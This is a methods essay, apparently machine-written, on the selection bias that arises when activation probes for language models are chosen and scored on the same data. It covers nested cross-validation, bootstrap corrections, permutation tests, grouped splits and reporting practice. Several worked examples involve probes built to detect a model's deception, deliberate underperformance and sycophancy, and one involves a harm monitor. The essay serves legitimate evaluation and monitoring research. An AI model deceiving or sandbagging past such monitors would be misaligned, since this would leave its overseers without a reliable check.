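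Researchers can also adopt a setting from earlier work. Yoo and Skapars probed layer 15 because a previous study had found that it gave the highest AUROC across domains. If the earlier study used the same test datasets, however, the adopted setting was partly selected on the new study's test data.

A probe can also be chosen in advance based on what it is supposed to detect. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of the 100 directions from the training examples and rate how well it was likely to transfer. Using only the 19 top-rated directions raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for the insider-trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap to the probes chosen with target labels. For deliberate underperformance, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap.

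The second remedy is a development set, a labelled sample from the target source that researchers use to choose a probe and then leave out of the test. This addresses the mismatch directly and suits a developer who knows where the probe will run. But the resulting score measures performance on a source with available labels, so it is weaker evidence of performance on a source nobody has seen. A small sample also limits how many candidates researchers can usefully compare, as happened with the 150 replies in the deception study. A development set from a third source, like the role-played lies in the lie-detector study, avoids using target labels but may lead researchers to choose the wrong layer for the target.

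With several labelled datasets, researchers can leave out one at a time. They choose and train the probe on the others, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) uses this design to detect false answers and faulty reasoning steps. For each target dataset, it chooses the layer

L = argmax_j (1/S) Σ_s AUROC(s, j)

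where S is the number of remaining datasets and AUROC(s, j) is the validation score on dataset s at layer j. Each score comes from a probe fitted on 70% of that dataset and validated on the other 30%. The target's labels have no influence on the layer.

This rule favours layers where the property is easy to read within each dataset, which may not be the layers where a probe transfers best between datasets. A stricter version would also leave out each remaining dataset in turn, fit the probe on the others, and choose the layer where the probe does best on the datasets left out.

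The number of datasets limits how reliably either version selects the best probe. Suppose layer 20 is better than layer 12 on average, but its advantage varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.05. An estimate of the average advantage from five datasets then has a standard error of about 0.022, however many examples each dataset contains. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several probe architectures on 29 datasets, leaving out one at a time, and found that their ranking varied between datasets. On one dataset, the linear probe found the largest share of positive examples, although more flexible probes did better on average.

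Leaving out datasets doesn't prevent selection on test data if researchers choose the layer after seeing the test scores. If they test 32 layers and report the one with the highest average over the left-out datasets, all of those datasets have influenced the choice. Researchers need to choose the layer separately in each round, using only the datasets that weren't left out, so the layer may differ between rounds. The average score then measures the procedure for choosing a probe, which someone would also use on the next unfamiliar dataset.

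## Evaluation designs that keep selection away from the test data

Examples that helped to choose a probe can't also give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. Researchers follow this rule when they leave out one dataset at a time and choose the layer afresh in each round. Several designs follow it, and they differ mainly in how many probes they require and how many examples count towards the final score. For the example group, with 1,200 labelled statements and 960 configurations, the designs require between 961 and about 24,000 probes.

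### Splitting once and scoring once

The simplest design is the three-way split:

1. Fit all 960 configurations on the 800 training statements.
2. Score each one on the 200 validation statements and choose the best.
3. Refit the chosen configuration on the training and validation statements together.
4. Score this one probe on the 200 test statements and report the result.

This takes 961 fits, or 16 minutes at one second per fit. The reported score has no selection optimism, whether the grid has 960 configurations or 10,000. But it is imprecise because it is based on only 200 statements. At 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The design also works only once, because if the group dislikes the score, adds a pooling method and tests again, it has started to use the test statements as validation data.

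Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, used a version of this design to search 312 configurations of a probe for telling AI-written social-media posts about disasters from human ones. Their probes used the activations of OSM-Det, a public detector of AI-written posts that did little better than chance on their data. The configurations combined 13 sets of activations, two pooling methods and six values of C, each with and without standardisation. Zhou and Zhan fitted every probe on 3,600 posts, chose one by its AUROC on 1,200 others, set its threshold on a further 1,200, and tested it on another 12,000. They kept all posts about a disaster in the same set, because such posts share place names and hashtags that a probe could memorise.

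The chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.819 on the posts that Zhou and Zhan used to choose it and 0.817 on the test posts. If all 312 configurations had been equally good, we would expect a larger drop. An AUROC of 0.82 on 1,200 balanced posts has a standard error of about 0.012, so the best of 312 scores would be about 0.011 too high if the scores had a correlation of 0.9, and 0.035 too high if they were independent. Many configurations were probably much worse than the best, which reduces the inflation from selection. But the two sets of posts also come from different disasters, and slightly easier test posts could have hidden some of the inflation. The difference of 0.002 is therefore only a rough guide to its size. The test score is free of selection bias, whatever its value, because Zhou and Zhan chose the probe without using the test posts.

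The score still doesn't show that the probe detects AI authorship. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as a post's length and whether it contained a hashtag, separated original human posts from factual AI-written ones with an AUROC of 0.784. The linear probe scored 0.733 on the same task, and only 0.594 after Zhou and Zhan removed hashtags, links and similar markers and repeated the search. Using separate data for selection can't reveal whether a probe relies on such markers, because the test posts contain them too.

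### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation lets every statement count towards the score, but the ordinary version uses the same score to choose a configuration and to report its accuracy. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs and so removes the bias that Varma and Simon measured. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the 1,200 statements into five folds of 240 and set one fold aside.
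2. Run the whole search by ordinary cross-validation on the other four folds, which fits each configuration four times.
3. Refit the configuration with the best average on all four folds, and score it on the fold set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat for each of the five folds and average the five scores.

Each round takes 4 × 960 + 1 = 3,841 fits, so the five rounds needed for the estimate take 19,205. To get a probe to use, the group also runs an ordinary cross-validated search on all five folds and refits the best configuration. This takes another 4,801 fits, for a total of 24,006. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the general formula as K²C + K + 1 for K folds and C configurations. At one second per fit, the whole procedure would take almost seven hours.

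In return, all 1,200 statements count towards the score, which reduces the margin of error from about 6 points to about 2.5. The reduction is approximate because the probes share much of their training data. For the same reason, the standard deviation of the fold scores describes how much the folds differ but does not necessarily measure the uncertainty of their average, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*.

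Each of the five rounds may produce a different configuration, so the average score measures the search procedure rather than any single probe. It usually slightly underestimates the final probe's accuracy, because each scored probe was trained on only four fifths of the statements.

### What belongs in the inner loop

Every step that learns from the data has to take place without the fold that will score the result. For a probe, this includes:

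- computing the means and spreads for feature scaling
- reducing the activations to fewer dimensions
- choosing the layer, the pooling method, the classifier family and C
- breaking ties between configurations
- setting the classification threshold, if the group reports accuracy

The group can compute the activations beforehand, because the network is frozen and learns nothing from the statements. The group can also fix any setting in advance without looking at the data.

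Preprocessing steps run outside the cross-validation loop inflate accuracy most when they use the labels. Suppose a group has activations for 1,200 statements, and the activations are pure noise in 4,096 independent dimensions. The group computes the difference between the class means from all the statements, projects each activation onto that difference, and only then cross-validates a classifier on the resulting number. The classifier would be right about 97% of the time, although its true accuracy is 50%, because each statement helped determine the direction used to classify it. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect would be smaller. Scaling on all the statements leaks much less because it doesn't use the labels, but scaling inside the loop takes almost no extra computation.

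A check on tuning can also miss part of the search. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 language models for whether an answer is correct, using 817 questions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions with partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels, and fitted this step on the training folds only. To test whether tuning had inflated their scores, they compared ordinary with nested cross-validation on two models. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large, and they concluded that their tuning had not inflated the results.

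This comparison can't support that conclusion, because the ordinary version always used 8 dimensions, so its score wasn't inflated by choosing the best of several dimensions. The nested version chose among ten numbers of dimensions, so the differences mostly reflect how good a choice 8 is. For GPT-2-Large, 8 is a poor choice. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.786 with 5 dimensions and 0.761 with 8. The nested search, which could choose fewer than 8 dimensions, scored 0.788.

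A better comparison is between the nested score and the ordinary cross-validation score for the best fixed number of dimensions. Cho and colleagues report results for 1, 5 and 8 dimensions in one table, and 5 is the best for both models. With 5 dimensions, ordinary cross-validation gives a score 0.011 higher than the nested score for Qwen2-7B (0.916 against 0.905) and 0.002 lower for GPT-2-Large. Both differences are small compared with the standard deviation between folds (0.04 to 0.05), so choosing the number of dimensions probably inflated the scores very little.

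The effect of choosing the layer remains untested. The main text describes an inner loop that chooses both the layer and the number of dimensions, but the appendix describes a search over dimensions only. Any inflation from choosing the layer is probably small too. With 817 correct and 817 incorrect answers, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.0075. If Qwen2-7B's 28 layers were equally good, the AUROC of the best one would be 0.005 too high if the layers' scores had a correlation of 0.9, or 0.015 too high if the scores were independent. This hardly matters for the claim that correctness is decodable, but it could affect comparisons between models, because several of the 11 differ by no more than 0.01.

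### Choosing a probe and estimating its accuracy

Nested cross-validation takes five times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation, but the group ends up with the same probe because in both cases it comes from an ordinary search on all the data. Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* that people who only want to pick a good classifier can usually do without the nested version. Cawley had helped document the bias of ordinary cross-validation eight years earlier.

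"Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications" compared 12 classification algorithms on 115 datasets. For each of six random splits, the study used half of each dataset to pick the best algorithm twice, once by the ordinary cross-validation score of its best settings and once by its nested score. It then measured both picks on the other half. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Among the three strongest algorithms, they agreed 71% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The difference in accuracy between the two picks was, on average, smaller than the error of the nested estimates.

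Ordinary cross-validation works for this purpose because the algorithms all had between one and three settings to tune, so tuning inflated their scores about equally. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of settings, and none of their datasets came from text classification. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about comparisons between a probing method with 960 configurations and a baseline with one.

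They also restrict their advice to practitioners, so it doesn't apply to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another. In their data, gradient boosting ranked first by the ordinary score and third by the nested score. They suspect it overfitted because it had one more setting to tune than the two algorithms that scored closest to it.

A group can use ordinary cross-validation to pick a layer for a monitor. To measure how accurate the monitor is, it needs a separate test set, nested cross-validation or a correction for the bias that picking the layer introduces. Most probing papers also need one of these, because they publish an accuracy or compare methods.

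### Correcting the score with stored predictions

Tsamardinos and colleagues found a way to correct the bias without fitting any more probes. Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one:

1. Cross-validate all 960 configurations on the 1,200 statements, and save each configuration's prediction for each statement from the round in which that statement was held out. The result is a table with 1,200 rows and 960 columns.
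2. Draw 1,200 rows at random with replacement. Some rows come up several times, and about 440 don't come up at all.
3. Find the configuration with the highest accuracy on the drawn rows.
4. Record that configuration's accuracy on the rows that were left out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the recorded accuracies.

The search takes 4,801 fits, including the final probe, and steps 2 to 5 involve only counting. Each round chooses a configuration again on one set of rows and scores it on another, so the lucky predictions that got it chosen don't count towards its score. The middle 95% of the recorded accuracies also gives a confidence interval.

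In simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations, the ordinary cross-validation score of the best configuration was up to 17 percentage points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction gave slightly low estimates, on average 1.3 points below the nested ones. The largest gap, 3.4 points, occurred with 20 examples. The estimates are probably low because each bootstrap round picks a configuration using only about 63% of the distinct examples, which makes the choice slightly worse.

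Tsamardinos and colleagues also tested the methods on nine real datasets with 610 configurations. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance with up to 100 examples, but this bias had almost disappeared at 500. The correction might therefore be small for the example group, which has 1,200 statements. But if all 960 configurations were equally good, the best ordinary cross-validation score would still be about 1.3 points too high at a correlation of 0.9.

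To use this method with AUROC, the group has to make sure that scores from different folds are on the same scale. The predictions in one column come from five probes, one per fold, and a score of 2 from one probe may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. Accuracy doesn't have this problem because each prediction is either right or wrong.

An older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani also avoids extra fits. For each fold, it subtracts the error of the configuration that did best in that fold from the error of the overall winner, then adds the average difference to the reported error. With very small folds, some configuration nearly always gets every example right by luck, so the correction can double the error. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that it could turn an error rate of 70% into an impossible 140%.

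The bootstrap correction also works with a single held-out set, so the group can still use it after mistakenly scoring all 960 configurations on its 200 test statements. It resamples those 200 rows of predictions many times. In each round, it chooses the best configuration on the resampled rows, which cover about 126 distinct statements, and scores that configuration on the other 74. The estimate will be imprecise, but it won't be inflated the way the highest test score is.

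| Design | Probe fits | Statements that count towards the score | Approximate 95% margin at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way split | 961 | 200 | ±6 points |
| Cross-validated choice with a separate test set | 4,801 | 200 | ±6 points |
| Nested cross-validation | 24,006 | 1,200 | ±2.5 points |
| Cross-validation with bootstrap correction | 4,801 | 1,200 | ±2.5 points or slightly more |

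A confidence interval that ignores the search can be as misleading as the reported accuracy. Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, studied medical researchers who build several scores to predict patients' survival, keep the best, and compare it with a standard score that they don't refit. The usual bootstrap correction treats the chosen score as the only one they built. In Karim's simulations, its 95% intervals for the improvement contained the true value 94% of the time with one candidate but only 70% of the time with 100. When the new score was actually no better than the standard one, researchers with 100 candidates would have claimed an improvement about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. When the selection was repeated within each bootstrap sample, the intervals contained the true value about 92% of the time.

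Karim found that larger samples don't fix the problem. This follows from the formula for selection optimism, because the optimism and the standard error both shrink with the square root of the number of examples. For 960 equally good probes whose test scores have a correlation of 0.9, the optimism is about one standard error, whatever the size of the test set. An ordinary 95% interval around the highest test score would contain the true accuracy only about 84% of the time. Comparing the best probe with a fixed baseline, such as prompt length, has the same problem.

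### Permutation tests for a whole sweep

When the true signal is weak, researchers may first want to know whether their probe beats chance. A permutation test shuffles the labels among the statements, which breaks any link between labels and activations, and repeats the analysis for each of N shuffles. If b of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1).

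The repeated analysis has to include every choice made in the original. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows what happens when it includes only some of them. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question and mostly just answered the rest. Jalal-Kamali trained probes to predict the type of response from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each activation has 8,192 dimensions, far more than the 100 examples, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the activations predict the response.

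Jalal-Kamali probed every fourth layer, 20 in all. At each layer, he used an inner cross-validation to choose the penalty and an outer one to measure balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The score rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, with a peak of 0.866. He then shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and repeated the procedure each time, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 onwards, the score with the real labels was higher than all 200 scores with shuffled labels, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

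Each of these p-values is valid for a layer chosen in advance, but not for the layer with the highest score. If there were no signal and the scores at the 20 layers were independent, at least one layer would have a p-value below 0.05 about 64% of the time. A test of the highest score has to repeat the sweep:

1. Run the sweep over all layers with the real labels and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
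3. Repeat the whole sweep, including any tuning, and record its highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

The standard alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of layers. With 200 shuffles and 20 layers, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 20/201, or about 0.10, so no layer can reach 0.05, however strong its signal. The test of the maximum can reach 0.005 with the same number of fits.

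In this case the correction wouldn't change the conclusion. With 42 and 58 examples in the two classes, the best of 20 independent guessers would average a balanced accuracy of about 0.60, far below 0.866. But a permutation test, even of the maximum, doesn't correct the peak score itself. The eleven layers from 36 to 76 all score between 0.83 and 0.87, and a single score in that range has a standard error of about 0.035. If these layers are equally good, their true accuracy is probably nearer 0.85, and the peak is about two points too high. The lead over a control probe on a much smaller model, which scored 0.72, would then be 13 points, not almost 15. Jalal-Kamali published the range as well as the peak, and used layer 40, one of the eleven, in later experiments that changed the model's behaviour.

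Repeating a large search for every shuffle takes a lot of computation. For the example group, 200 shuffles of a cross-validated search over 960 configurations take 960,000 fits, or 11 days at one second each. With a separate test set, the group can keep the fitted probes and shuffle only the 200 test labels, which takes very little computation. Even if it has picked the best of 960 test scores, it can compare that score with the best score of the same 960 probes on each set of shuffled labels.

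Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, took biographies, changed a year in each, and asked a language model to break them into separate claims. The model sometimes copied the changed year and sometimes restored the true one from memory. Probes trained on a different dataset, NQ-Swap, separated the two kinds of claim with an AUROC of up to 0.98. Yen then shuffled the claims' labels 2,000 times and recorded the highest AUROC over 21 layers each time. The p-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles.

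This result rules out luck in the labels and in the choice of layer, but it doesn't show that the trained probe found anything specific. At the last layer, where the probe scored 0.98, the AUROCs of random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The two kinds of claim evidently differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction often separates them. Yen therefore compared the probe with 2,000 random directions at each layer and corrected for the 21 layers. This test was much harder to pass than the one with shuffled labels. Only the last layer remained significant, and only for two of the three ways of drawing the directions.

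### Keeping related examples together

All these designs assume that the scored examples are new to the probe. A random split can break this assumption when examples are related. For example, NQ-Swap examples come in pairs that share a question. In one version, the passage agrees with the usual answer, and in the other, someone replaced that answer with a different name. Yen trained probes on 852 activations from such pairs to tell the two versions apart.

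When Yen split the activations at random, one version of a pair often ended up in the training data and the other in the test data, and the probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far worse than guessing. With a grouped split, which keeps both versions on the same side, the accuracy was 0.56. The leak lowered the score because the two versions have nearly the same activation but opposite labels. A probe that can't detect the conflict but has learned one version's label will wrongly give the other version the same label. In a random 80–20 split, about four fifths of the test examples have their partner in the training data, so a probe that copied the partner's label in those cases and guessed in the rest would be right only 10% of the time.

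Researchers can't use such scores to choose a layer, because the leak distorts some layers' scores more than others. The distortion is greatest where the activations mainly reflect the topic and smallest where they clearly reflect the conflict. In Yen's case the damage may have been small, though it took the grouped split to show this. The random split had favoured layer 20, which also reached 0.88 with the grouped split, about the best of any layer. Even the grouped score was not a good guide to transfer, since layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63 on the biography claims, compared with 0.98 for layer 28.

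Leaks raise the score when related examples have the same label. If windows of one patient's brain recording appear on both sides of a split, a probe can predict the diagnosis from features that identify the patient. Repeating the cross-validation doesn't fix this. Baygin and colleagues point out that the scores can then be very stable but still measure how well the probe works on people in its training data rather than on new patients.

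Every step that splits the data has to keep groups together, including the inner loop. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question together in their outer folds, but the inner folds they used to choose the number of dimensions only balanced the classes. The final scores still come from unseen questions, so this leak can't inflate them directly, but it may have led to a worse choice of dimensions. When the data are pairs of one true and one false statement, a bootstrap correction should resample whole pairs rather than single statements, and a permutation test should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. An ordinary shuffle would create pairs with two true or two false labels, which the real data never contain.

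Which examples must stay on the same side of a split depends on the claim. To claim that a probe detects false statements about new topics, a research group has to keep all statements about a topic on one side, even if no two statements are alike. The number of topics then limits the precision of the score, as the number of people did for the EEG windows from four people. If the research group's 1,200 statements covered only 12 topics, a five-fold split would leave two or three topics in each fold, and the margin of 2.5 points for nested cross-validation would be far too narrow.

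## What a probing report should state

Readers can't tell whether a study chose its settings without using the test data unless the authors describe their design, and authors often leave out how they searched for those settings. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 92% reported the data splits and 74% reported the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of settings tried and 8% the range searched.

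Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reviews from 17 fields that had identified leakage in 294 papers. They also examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth.

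They want researchers to answer 21 questions about possible leakage, which they divide into eight types. Choosing a layer by its test score is closest to the type they call feature selection on training and test data. They concede that researchers can answer wrongly, and that nobody can check the answers without the code and data. The broader 32-item checklist in *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) also covers model selection, tuning, baselines and uncertainty.

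These lists apply to probing too, but they don't specifically include the number of configurations, the tie-break rule or the scores at every layer. Probing papers should report all three, because searching over hundreds of probes takes little computing time and a peak at one layer means little without the scores at neighbouring layers.

### Seven items and the errors they expose

| What to state | Error it exposes |
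|---|---|
| Every setting tried, and the total number of configurations | The best of hundreds of scores looks like a single result |
| Which data decided each choice, and when | Selection on test data, or choices made after seeing the results |
| The tie-break rule | A software default made the choice, or the authors picked the rule by its test result |
| The score at every layer | A lucky peak, or a broad plateau described as one location |
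| The number of test examples and of independent groups | Related examples make the score look more precise than it is |
| An interval, which must repeat the selection if the scored data influenced it | The margin of error ignores the search |
| Simple baselines, tuned by the same search | The probe leads because it had more tries, or because it reads surface features |

Configurations are harder to count when a search has several stages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first compared every fifth layer, then tried different classifiers and pooling methods on the five best layers, and finally tried six penalties on the winning combination. The paper names the dataset and score that guided the search, so readers can see what each stage might have inflated. The number of tries can also differ between models by accident. Acharya and colleagues first probed every fourth layer, which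 gave deeper models more tries, then switched to 12 layers for every model.

A report should state whether a setting was chosen before or after a sweep, because one chosen afterwards can favour one side of a comparison. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares a probe with a model's own answers about changes that researchers made to its activations. At the main setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. The paper discloses that the researchers chose this setting after examining the sweep. It also reports that the model's answers reached 89.6% when the setting was selected for them. Without the 89.6% figure, readers might have concluded that the model can't report such changes.

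A probing report can state its tie-break rule in one sentence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists its five penalty values and states that exact ties go to the heavier penalty and the earlier layer. In the harm-monitor study by Mishra and colleagues, the choice of tie-break rule made a difference of 7.6 percentage points in the share of harmful requests caught.

Authors who repeat the layer selection should also report how often each layer was chosen. Over Di Cicco's 50 splits, layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times, so the data don't clearly favour either. In *Legible Failures* (2026), the chosen layer changed with the random seed for 10 of 16 models. *RAPTOR* (2026) gives the layer curves for all 36 combinations of model and dataset, along with the accuracy at the layer chosen on validation data and the average over layers.

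Giving baselines "the same search" is difficult when the methods have different numbers of settings. Dodge and colleagues suggest plotting the expected best validation score against the number of tries n. If a researcher has already scored N random configurations, the estimate is

Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of the N scores that meet the condition. In their test on movie-review sentiment, logistic regression was ahead with fewer than 10 tries and a neural network was ahead with more. A paper that reported only one budget could have supported either conclusion.

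Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula can draw the same configuration twice and waste a try. They derived an unbiased alternative. Both are useful for comparing search budgets, but the reported accuracy still has to come from separate test data.

### One result, reported twice

Suppose the example group has searched its 960 configurations and also scored all of them on the test data. It could write this:

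> Using 1,200 labelled statements, we trained linear probes and evaluated them on held-out data. The best probe, at layer 19, classifies 85% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The model therefore represents truth at layer 19.

Or it could write this:

> We compared 960 linear probes, covering 32 layers, three pooling methods (last token, mean and maximum), two classifiers (logistic regression and linear SVM) and five values of C (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10). We fitted each on 800 statements and chose the one with the highest accuracy on 200 validation statements, breaking ties by validation AUROC and then by the earlier layer. This gave layer 16, mean pooling, logistic regression and C = 0.01. We refitted this probe on all 1,000 statements, and it classifies 80% of 200 test statements correctly (95% interval 72% to 87%). We computed the interval by resampling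 the 20 test topics, none of which occur in the other data. Validation accuracy stays within three points of its peak from layer 13 to layer 22, and the appendix shows the full curve. A classifier given only which words occur, chosen from 960 settings on the same validation data, reaches 68%. The highest test accuracy of any probe was 85%, at layer 19, which is the most that any way of choosing among our probes could have scored on these test statements.

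Both numbers in the short version are correct, but the 85% is misleading because "best" doesn't tell readers that a choice was made on the test data. The long version reports 80% as the main result and lets readers see the five-point oracle gap, which isn't necessarily all inflation.

"Held-out data" could mean 200 statements or 600, and they could cover about 20 topics or 200. The long version gives both numbers, and its interval is wider than the 74% to 86% that 200 unrelated statements would give. The tie-break also matters here, because several of the 960 configurations may well tie for first place on only 200 statements.

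The short version compares the probe with chance, which the probe beats by 35 points. The probe beats the word-based classifier by 12 points. The claim about layer 19 is not supported, because ten layers do about equally well on the validation data and the validation rule picked a layer other than 19.

### Two published examples

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes to tell vulnerable Python functions from their fixed versions. The search covered layers, four pooling methods and three values of C. Wiryadi chose each probe by five-fold cross-validation, kept every software project on one side of each split, and listed the winners with both scores:

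| Model | Layer | Pooling | Cross-validated AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | Maximum | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | Rolling window | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 7 | Maximum | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Devstral-Small | 21 | Maximum | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17 | Maximum | 0.846 | 0.787 |

The average falls from 0.840 to 0.814. Selection optimism would produce such a drop, but so could chance. With 152 held-out functions, each score has a standard error of about 0.034, and averaging over models doesn't reduce that error much because all five probes are tested on the same functions.

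Wiryadi doesn't give the number of layers tried, so readers can't tell how many configurations the sweep covered. If it included all 32 layers of the Llama model, it tried 384 configurations. Wiryadi also omits the number of training functions, the number of projects, the layer curves and intervals for these AUROCs. All five models ended up with C = 0.01, the smallest value tried, so a smaller value, and so a stronger penalty, might have worked better.

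The study also gives each model's accuracy when asked directly whether a function is vulnerable, supposedly on the same 152 functions. Three of the five figures (0.524, 0.518 and 0.488) don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 152, so they probably come from a different number of functions. The study also lacks a baseline that uses only the text. A fix often adds a check, so length alone might distinguish the vulnerable function from the fixed one in some pairs.

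*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives a more complete report, with a table of settings, the cross-validation curve over all 32 layers for each behaviour, and bootstrap intervals for every probe on every test set. For deception, the AUROC is at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the study's rule of taking the earliest of the best layers selected layer 12. Readers can see from the curve that these ten layers perform almost equally well, so a claim that deception is read best at layer 12 would reflect the selection rule as much as the model.

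The study took its penalty from earlier work. That can't inflate the scores, but it may put logistic regression at a disadvantage. The study also picks the best of five probes by test score, and its intervals don't account for that choice. On the combined deception data from other sources, the top probe has an AUROC of 0.722, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.76. If five probes were equally good and their scores were independent, the highest score would be about 0.02 too high, and the top probe leads the next by only 0.026. The study has no text baseline either. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the sycophancy probes merely detect replies that echo the user.

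### When a paper says only "best layer"

Many papers leave out more than these two, but a rough check is still possible, as *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) illustrates. Aiersilan probed three language models on four datasets of 400 true and false answers each, and reported AUROCs at the "best block", the layer with the highest average over three random seeds. Aiersilan split the data 70:10:20 into training, validation and test sets, but didn't specify in the main text whether validation or test scores determined the best block.

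In the worst case, the test scores were used to choose the layer. The linear probe on Llama has an AUROC of 0.914 on TruthfulQA. The test set is a fifth of the 400 answers, or 80, which gives a standard error of about 0.033. With 33 layers to choose from, the optimism formula estimates that the AUROC is inflated by 0.07 if the layers' scores are independent and by 0.02 if their correlation is 0.9. If a paper doesn't give the number of configurations, a generous guess is good enough, because even 1,000 would raise these estimates only to about 0.11 and 0.03.

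The layer curve helps narrow the range of possible inflation. When two neighbouring layers are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1−ρ)), where σ is the standard error of one score and ρ is their correlation. Here that is 0.047 for independent scores and 0.015 at ρ = 0.9. A curve that repeatedly jumps by 0.05 between neighbouring layers therefore suggests inflation near the top of the range, and a smooth curve suggests inflation near the bottom. Aiersilan describes the curves as smooth, but this doesn't guarantee low inflation, because distant layers can differ much more than neighbouring ones.

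Finally, a report should state whether the same layer scores best on every dataset. For the linear probe on Llama, the best layers on the four datasets were 13, 15, 17 and 32. Aiersilan calls the choice arbitrary on the synthetic dataset, where several layers score about 1.000, and estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower scores by at most 0.02. We would expect the best layer to vary like this if many layers performed about equally well. Any of those layers would make a good detector, but the highest score is still the best of many similar ones.

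So the scores may be a few hundredths too high. The main finding would still hold, because the rival methods that sample several answers from the model never exceed 0.541. But an error of that size could affect the comparison between linear and multilayer probes, which differ by at most 0.010, and the ranking of the three models on TruthfulQA, where the linear scores range from 0.904 to 0.915.

This check can show which conclusions would survive selection on test data, but not that such selection took place. Subtracting the estimate from the score doesn't produce a corrected accuracy. An estimate based on the number of layers also misses problems unrelated to the search, such as overlap between training and test facts. Aiersilan built the synthetic dataset from one true and one false statement for each of 78 facts. That makes 156 statements, but the dataset has 400, so facts must recur. The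 split balanced the classes but didn't keep statements of the same fact together, so a probe may have been trained on many of the test facts.

### Keeping the best test score as an upper bound

Researchers who have scored every configuration on the test data should report the highest score, labeled as such, next to the test score of the configuration chosen on validation data. The highest score is the most that any selection rule could have achieved with those configurations on that test set. If it is high but the validation-chosen score is poor, the validation data may have failed to identify a better probe. If both are low, the case that the property can't be decoded is stronger.

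Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, kept both. They build small logic circuits from sparse-autoencoder features and compare them with ordinary probes on 24 tasks. An earlier version of their analysis had chosen the number of features by test accuracy. They switched to validation data and published the old averages beside the new ones:

| Method | Best on test | Chosen on validation |
|---|---|---|
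| Best probe on plain activations | 84.06% | 83.84% |
| Probe on all autoencoder features | 82.60% | 81.66% |
| Circuit found by search, up to 5 gates | 81.70% | 80.49% |
| Circuit compiled from a classifier, up to 10 gates | 79.57% | 78.17% |
| Circuit trained by gradient descent | 79.32% | 78.42% |
| Circuit compiled from a classifier, up to 5 gates | 78.48% | 78.48% |

Scores fall more for some methods than for others when validation selection replaces test selection. The lead of plain activations over the autoencoder probe, for example, grows from 1.46 points to 2.18. Spanioli and David write that the order of the methods stays the same, but the order of the last three rows changes completely. Readers can see this only because the table reports scores under both kinds of selection. The gaps between the two scores probably overstate the inflation, since most of the test sets are far larger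 than the 100 validation examples.

Reporting the best test score is also useful for a rival method. Wiryadi compared each code-security probe with whichever way of prompting the same model did best on the test cases. Any inflation from that choice raises the prompting score, so it can't explain the probe's lead.

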